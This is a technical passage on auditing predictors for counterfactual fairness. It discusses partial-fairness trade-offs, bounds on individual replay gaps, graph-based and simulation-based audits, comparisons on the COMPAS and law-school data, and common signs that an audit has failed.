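The paper gives two opposite rules for when B is smaller than δ. The explanation of the theorem sets α to 1, which leaves the original predictor uncorrected, while Algorithm 2 sets α to 0, which applies the full correction. Setting α to 0 is safer. A programmer who implements the formula without a separate check for this case could get α = 1 instead, because squaring turns a large negative B − δ into a large positive number, which the formula then caps at 1. A more practical approach is to start from α = B/Û, measure unfairness on people whose data wasn't used in the fitting, and lower α if the unfairness exceeds the budget.

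### Whether partial fairness is defensible

The best argument for allowing some unfairness comes from disagreement about the causal model. Russell, Kusner and colleagues point out in *When Worlds Collide* that each additional model adds constraints, until only constant predictors satisfy them all. They propose that a person's prediction should change by at most a tolerance τ (their ε) when S changes, with probability at least 1 − δ′ given the person's features and group. To train such a predictor, they penalize changes larger than τ in any of the candidate models. On law-school and criminal reoffending data, this let them gradually adjust the balance between accuracy and fairness in two causal models at once, although they required the condition to hold for only 95% of individuals.

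In the school's plus and minus models, requiring exact fairness under replay in both forces a prediction of 65 for everyone, with an excess risk of 45.83. If the school tolerates a change of 5 points in either model, the most accurate straight-line predictor gives 67 + z in group 0 and 63 in group 1, and the excess risk drops to 26.67. But four of those five points come from bringing back a difference between the groups' averages, which is what the school most wanted to remove.

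A limit for each person is also stronger than a limit on average unfairness. In the plus model, mixing with α = 0.25 leaves a gap of 2.5 points for the lowest-ranked students and 7.5 for the highest. Russell and colleagues similarly object to averaging fair predictors over several causal models, because the average can still violate fairness badly for a particular individual in one or even all of those models.

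The case for partial fairness is weakest when the recorded outcomes are biased. Suppose the fair prediction, 65 + 7.5z, is the best estimate of the grades students would earn under unbiased marking. The mixture with α = 0.25 then adds 6.77 to the squared error measured against those unbiased grades, and it appears more accurate on the recorded grades only because it reproduces their bias.

Partial fairness is defensible as a temporary step, such as when an insurer phases in new prices, or as a way to allow for uncertainty that the analyst has described but cannot resolve. It is a poor substitute for deciding which influences of S are legitimate. If the school thinks that half of the gap reflects real differences in learning, it should specify which influences of S produce that half and put that judgement into the causal model, where others can dispute it.

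## Auditing a finished predictor

An auditor usually has to measure how far a predictor that someone else built departs from a fairness constraint. The measure has to match the constraint, because the same predictor can score perfectly on one measure and badly on another. When the constraint uses replayed noise, the data give only a range of possible answers, so reporting a single number requires a causal assumption.

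### Matching the measurement to the constraint

To check the constraint on averages, the auditor needs the difference between interventional means, E[f₀] − E[f₁]. Nothing confounds S in the model of V, S and ε, so this equals the difference between the groups' average predictions. If S and the features had a common cause, the auditor would have to compare people with the same value of that cause, then average the differences over its distribution in the population.

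Generali Lince and colleagues use the unfairness U for the re-sampled constraint. With two groups, U is w₀w₁ times the average squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the groups' prediction distributions at the same V.

For replay, the auditor needs the replay gap, E[(f₀ − f₁)²], the mean squared difference between a person's predictions in the two groups. The three measures for the original school example are as follows.

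| Predictor | Difference in averages | U | Replay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 10 | 27.08 | 108.3 to 175 |
| Equal averages only | 0 | 2.08 | 8.3 to 75 |
| Quantile map | 0 | 0 | 0 to 75 |
| Latent-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measures also require different data and assumptions.

| Measurement | Data | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | Predictions and S for a representative sample | Nothing confounds S |
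| U | The same, plus each person's V | The same, and a correct V with members of every group at each value |
| Replay gap | The same, plus each person's prediction in the other group | The same, and a coupling between the two worlds |

The auditor can make the first two measurements from a file of past predictions, but to compute a replay gap, the auditor must also be able to run the predictor on imagined students.

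To estimate U when V is continuous, Generali Lince and colleagues choose a grid of values of V, collect the test cases within a small window around each value, compare the groups' quantiles in each window, and average over the valid windows. A window is valid only if it contains members of both groups, so the audit may skip people whose estimated V reveals their group. An auditor should report what share of each group the comparison covers.

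Small samples also make a fair predictor look unfair, because two samples from the same distribution never match exactly. The true U of the school's quantile map is 0, but the measured U would be about 0.4 with 50 students per group and about 1.7 with 10. The auditor can estimate the U that sampling alone produces by shuffling the group labels within each window and measuring U again.

### What the interventional laws reveal about the replay gap

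The ranges in the table come from a general result. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, study quantities that depend on a person's outcomes under two treatments when only the distribution under each treatment is known. For the mean of any even power of the difference, they prove that pairing the outcomes in the same rank order gives the smallest possible value, and pairing them in opposite order gives the largest. Let Q_s(u) be the audited prediction at rank u in group s, among people with a given V. Then

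∫₀¹ (Q₀(u) − Q₁(u))² du ≤ E[(f₀ − f₁)² | V] ≤ ∫₀¹ (Q₀(u) − Q₁(1 − u))² du.

Each limit is sharp, meaning that some coupling attains it. For the unconstrained predictor, the lower limit is the average of (10 + 5ε)², or 108.3, and the upper limit is the average of (10 + 15ε)², or 175. For the quantile map, the difference is 0 under the same order and 15ε under the opposite order, so the limits are 0 and 75.

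The lower limit is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, so with two groups the replay gap is at least U/(w₀w₁), which is 4U when the groups are the same size. The upper limit does not necessarily fall when U does. In the school example, matching the spreads as well as the averages reduces U from 2.08 to 0 but leaves the upper limit at 75.

Knowing V narrows the range. In the version of the school where ability V is 1 or −1 and adds or subtracts 5 points, an auditor who compares students with the same V again gets limits of 108.3 and 175 for the unconstrained predictor. An auditor who ignores V has to allow for couplings that pair an able student with a less able one, which widens the limits to 104.2 and 279.2.

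Kawakami and Tian suggest when each extreme might be plausible. Two treatments that differ only in dose or delivery probably preserve people's order, while a remedial course that mainly helps the weakest students could reverse it. Neither description obviously fits a change of race or sex. Reporting the gap across a range of couplings is more informative, and is easy to do by varying De Lara's correlation ρ between the two worlds. For uniform noise, the rank correlation is r = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), and the gap is 141.7 − 33.3r for the unconstrained predictor and 37.5(1 − r) for the quantile map.

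| Correlation ρ | Unconstrained | Quantile map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 125.6 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 141.7 | 37.5 |
| −0.5 | 157.8 | 55.6 |
| −1 | 175.0 | 75.0 |

The quantile map does much better than the unconstrained predictor at every ρ, so the school can claim this improvement without knowing how the noise carries over. It still cannot claim that the map is fair to each student.

The two extreme couplings do not bound every quantity an auditor might want to know. For example, a regulator might ask what share of students would see their prediction change by more than 5 points. Under the quantile map, that share is zero if ranks carry over and two thirds if they reverse. But a coupling that moves each student half the ranking up or down changes every prediction by exactly 7.5 points, so the maximum share is 100%.

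### Which predictors pass under every coupling

An auditor might want a predictor that satisfies replay under every coupling. If V is known and such a predictor uses only X and S, its prediction must be constant at each value of V, though proving this requires only one coupling.

1. The interventional laws allow the two worlds to be independent once V is fixed. An SCM produces this coupling by giving each person a separate noise term for each group.
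2. Fix v and a threshold t, and let p = P(f₀ ≤ t | V = v). Replay requires f₀ = f₁ with probability one, so the chance that both are at most t is also p.
3. Since f₀ and f₁ are independent and have the same distribution, that chance is also p². Hence p = p², so p is 0 or 1.
4. This holds at every t. So f₀ has a single possible value at v, and f₁ has the same one.

Conversely, a predictor that is constant at each V passes under every coupling, because replay leaves V unchanged. The most accurate such predictor is the latent-only one, so a school that wants a guarantee for each individual without assuming a coupling must accept an excess risk of 45.83 instead of the quantile map's 27.08.

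### Bounds from the causal graph

Analysts often know, or are willing to assume, which variables cause which, but not the equations relating them. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, study auditing a yes/no classifier in that case, assuming there are no hidden common causes. They describe a person by a profile, a chosen set of features. It is impossible to determine the person's counterfactual chance of a yes from the data if, and only if, the profile includes a feature that S influences and that in turn influences the prediction.

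When the data do not determine a counterfactual feature, an auditor can bound the effect by using the feature's most and least favourable values. Suppose a school awards bursaries by a lottery whose odds depend on sex and on whether a pupil's homework marks are high or low. A boy with low marks has a 30% chance. A girl has a 40% chance with low marks and a 70% chance with high marks. Nobody knows which marks this boy would have had as a girl, so his chance would have been between 10 and 40 percentage points higher.

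The verdict then depends on how large a change the school tolerates. If it tolerates 5 points, the lottery is certainly unfair to him. At 40 points it is certainly fair, and at 20 the data can't determine whether it is fair. Allowing an "undetermined" verdict is an improvement on audits that must return a pass or a fail. Wu, Zhang and Wu also use the bounds to repair a classifier, with a linear program that randomly changes some decisions until the bounds lie within the tolerance.

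Their bounds can be wider than necessary because they ignore how common each feature value is. Suppose half the boys but only 10% of the girls have high marks, and only pupils with high marks get a bursary. For a boy with high marks, the bounds on his chance of a bursary had he been a girl are 0 and 100%. But if only 10% of the boys would have high marks as girls, at most a fifth of the boys who now have high marks would still have them, so the upper bound should be 20%.

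A regression auditor can apply the method to the event that a prediction exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 65, the bounds under the quantile map for the student in group 0 with a score of 75 are again 0 and 100%. They cannot be narrower here, because the student would receive 68.75 in the plus model, which is above the threshold, and 61.25 in the minus model, which is below it. The usual way to avoid such wide bounds is to assume more about the model. *PC-Fairness* (2019), which proposes a general framework for measuring causal fairness, says these simplifications can severely damage predictive performance.

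### Sampling the models that fit the data

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim allow for hidden common causes in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. Their procedure searches for causal graphs compatible with the data and discards any that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining graph, it repeatedly samples a set of equations and a distribution over the hidden causes that together fit the data, then calculates the effect of interest. The middle 95% of the results form the reported interval.

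The procedure works for categorical data because a hidden cause then needs only a limited number of states. In the simulation, with four yes/no variables, 17 states are enough to reproduce any data together with the effect. The intervals from 50,000 simulated people contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. A regression auditor would have to divide the predictions into bands, which quickly requires a lot of computation. With a binary S, and two features and a prediction each divided into ten bands, a hidden cause that affects all of them could need 2,001 states.

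They also audited COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They counted scores above 5 as high. For age, the intervals are mostly too wide to use. If defendants over 30 had been younger, the direct effect would have raised their chance of a high score by between 3 and 45 percentage points. The spurious effect of age, the part due to common causes, is between −26 and 32 points. In one version of the age audit, the sampler failed to converge for defendants with few previous charges.

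The race result is more precise, with a spurious effect between 23.5 and 27.7 points, because the assumed graph contains no directed path from race to the score. Under that graph, race has no causal effect on the score, so the spurious effect must equal the observed gap between the groups, 25.4 points. The interval reflects ordinary sampling error in that gap, which can be estimated without counterfactuals. Rho and colleagues conclude from the missing path that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, but this conclusion follows from the graph they assumed, whatever the size of the gap.

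Their intervals also depend on how the sampler weights models that fit the data equally well. More data would not help the school choose between its plus and minus models, so a 95% interval would partly reflect the sampler's starting assumptions. For a worst case, they suggest that an auditor report the smallest and largest sampled values instead.

### Simulating applicants for credit

An auditor who is willing to specify every equation can use simulation instead of bounds. Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023), in *Simulating counterfactuals*, audit credit-scoring models this way. In their setup, the auditor can submit an applicant and receive a predicted risk of default, but sees neither the model nor any real data.

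The algorithm generates possible hidden causes for an applicant, solves for the error terms that reproduce the applicant's continuous features, and resamples the candidates according to their probability. It then changes gender and ethnicity and runs the model again. Karvanen and colleagues did this for 1,000 simulated applicants, with 1,000 draws for each, and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest predicted risk over all combinations of gender and ethnicity.

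| | All variables | Without gender and ethnicity | Only non-sensitive direct causes of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with no difference | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| Difference below 0.01 | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Median difference | 0.00031 | 0.00032 | 0 |
| Largest difference | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0 |

In every model, changing the typical applicant's gender or ethnicity barely changes the predicted risk, but for one applicant the prediction shifts by 57 percentage points. The median alone would not show this, so a replay audit should always include the largest changes.

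The perfect result in the last column follows from the definition of fairness used. Karvanen and colleagues hold the non-sensitive direct causes of default, such as income and education, at their observed values when they change gender, so a model that uses only those variables receives the same inputs. Wu, Zhang and Wu start from the original definition, counterfactual fairness for a person's full set of features. Under that definition, changing gender could change some of these inputs, and the same model could fail.

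Karvanen and colleagues argue that a predictor is not fair in general if it is unfair under any reasonable causal model. This is a sound way to find problems, but "reasonable" has to exclude some couplings, since otherwise only predictors that are constant at each V would pass. The simulation can also fail without an obvious error. In their hardest test, with 50 variables and nine observed values to match, only 4% of 1,000 draws were distinct, and the simulated values had on average 38% of the correct standard deviation. With a million draws, they had 95% of it. An audit with too few draws will therefore understate how much a counterfactual could vary.

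### Audits under an uncertain graph

Valério and colleagues accounted for uncertainty about the graph by repeating the graph search on resampled data, as in the synthetic test described earlier. They also applied the method to the COMPAS data, training three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. They trained on 4,920 defendants, tested on 1,230, and resampled the training data 100 times.

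The audit found large racial effects when it excluded graphs in which other variables affect race, age or sex. The table gives the share of white defendants predicted not to reoffend whose prediction reversed when their race was changed to African-American.

| Classifier | Predictions that reverse | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% | 41.7 to 42.3% |
| Boosted trees | 28.8% | 28.8 to 28.8% |
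| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 24.5 to 29.1% |

Rho and colleagues audited the COMPAS score itself rather than these classifiers. They allow hidden common causes to explain why race and previous convictions are related, and they find no causal effect of race. Valério and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes and that race cannot be an effect, so any such relationship has to be an effect of race, and they find a large one. Both audits report narrow intervals.

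An interval can be narrow even when the graph is not well established. In a second test, Valério and colleagues used US census records to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. When they restricted the causal order, an uncertain result became a confident finding of unfairness towards women, but the resampled graphs disagreed more. Their measure of disagreement rose from 0.50 to 0.67, where 0 means that the graphs agree on every arrow.

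Their intervals also leave out uncertainty about the coupling, because every graph gets linear equations with additive errors, which preserve ranks. In the school example the graph is known, so such an audit would show almost no uncertainty, even though the quantile map's replay gap could be anything from 0 to 75.

A linear equation with the same noise in both groups would also get the school's spreads wrong. It would turn a score of 80 in group 0 into 70 in group 1, where nobody scores above 65. If the quantile map treated scores above 65 as the top of group 1, the audit would report a replay gap of 4.7 for a predictor that satisfies replay exactly in the plus model.

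### The law-school comparison

Generali Lince and colleagues compared three fair predictors on the law-school data, restricted to Black and white students. The base predictor was a quadratic regression on the LSAT score, race and the estimate of V. The estimates of V come from the structural model of Kusner and colleagues, an autoencoder (VAE) and the Fair VAE. Each figure is a ratio to the base predictor's figure, so 1 means no change.

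| Estimate of V | Predictor | Error | Unfairness U | Violation of demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural model | Latent-only | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| | Marginal parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| | Quantile map | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| VAE | Latent-only | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| | Marginal parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
| | Quantile map | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Fair VAE | Latent-only | 1.038 | 0.0003 | 0.0093 |
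| | Marginal parity | 1.024 | 0.43 | 0.0043 |
| | Quantile map | 1.027 | 0.014 | 0.0099 |

The latent-only predictor gives everyone with the same V the same prediction, so its U should be exactly 0. Its U with the structural model is 0.0015, which indicates how much unfairness the measurement itself creates. The earlier caveat applies to the errors in those rows, because the structural estimate of V uses the grade to be predicted.

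The ratios for the structural model are reasonable because the base predictor is clearly unfair. Its root mean squared error is about 0.861 and the quantile map's is about 0.908, so correction raises the squared error by about 0.08. The excess risk from full correction equals the unfairness it removes, so the base predictor's U should also be near 0.08.

With the VAE, the base predictor's measured U is only 0.0005, and every ratio divides by this number. Marginal parity's ratio of 16.6 therefore corresponds to an actual unfairness of about 0.008. With the structural model, its ratio of 0.088 corresponds to about 0.007. The actual unfairness is nearly the same in both cases, although the ratios make the method look like a failure with the VAE and a success with the structural model.

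Rounding makes this worse. The ratios 0.2, 0.4 and 16.6 equal 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0083 divided by 0.0005, so Generali Lince and colleagues probably divided figures they had already rounded. Their appendix reports 0.29, 0.35 and 15.5 for the same three predictors. An auditor should give the absolute unfairness next to any ratio, preferably in the units of the prediction.

The last column casts doubt on Generali Lince and colleagues' description of the quantile map as "stable" with the VAE, where it has the lowest error and the lowest U. The map leaves 77% of the base predictor's violation of demographic parity, when conditional parity should have removed it all. Race has probably leaked into V, which would also explain the small loss of accuracy. The Fair VAE results are more believable in this respect, because the violation falls to 1%.

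### A replay audit of the quantile map

Generali Lince and colleagues also compared the quantile map with the method of Zhou and colleagues, which averages each person's predictions over both worlds. They took the latent values and counterfactual students from Zhou and colleagues' own model and measured how much each student's prediction changes when race changes. They call this the total effect, and it measures the same failure as the replay gap. The figures below are absolute.

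| Predictor | Error | U | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.032 | 0.002 | 0.136 |
| Latent-only | 1.095 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Marginal parity | 1.038 | 0.001 | 0.143 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1.057 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Quantile map | 1.038 | 0.001 | 0.148 |

The quantile map halves the already tiny U but makes the replay result slightly worse. The correction can increase the changes for individuals, as a small example shows. Suppose group 0 has 90% of the people and predictions of 10ε, while group 1 has predictions of −5ε. The averages match and the ranks reverse, so the replay gap is 75. The quantile map gives both groups a spread close to the majority's, with predictions of 9.5ε and −9.5ε. The gap rises to 120.3 because the map widens the minority's predictions without correcting the reversal.

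The test is limited because the quantile map assumes that V is spread out and that predictions contain no ties, whereas the latent values from Zhou and colleagues' model were highly clustered. This clustering may explain part of the total effect of 0.148. It cannot explain all of it, because marginal parity ignores V and also increased the total effect.

The 0.000 for Zhou and colleagues is also weak evidence that their counterfactuals are right, since averaging over two worlds gives zero by construction if the audit uses the same counterfactuals as the predictor. Generali Lince and colleagues write that the strict constraint severely degrades accuracy, which seems exaggerated. It raises the error by 2.4% over the base, compared with 0.6% for the quantile map. For a school that trusts the counterfactuals, that is a modest loss of accuracy in return for removing the whole effect on individuals.

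### Common failures and their signs

- U falls and accuracy barely changes, but the groups' overall distributions stay apart. The estimate of V probably contains information about S.
- A ratio to the base predictor is very large or very small while the absolute figures are close to zero. The base was already nearly fair on that measure.
- U stays about the same after the auditor shuffles the group labels at each V. The sample is too small to show any unfairness beyond chance.
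- Many values of V occur in only one group. The audit has skipped the people at those values.
- U is near zero but the upper limit on the replay gap is high. The predictor may still treat individuals differently in ways that cancel out.
- Simulated people have features that nobody in their new group has. The equations describe at least one group badly.
- Few of the simulated draws are distinct, or repeated runs disagree. The simulation has not covered the possible hidden causes.
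- The median change is tiny and the largest is not. The predictor may seriously harm a few people.
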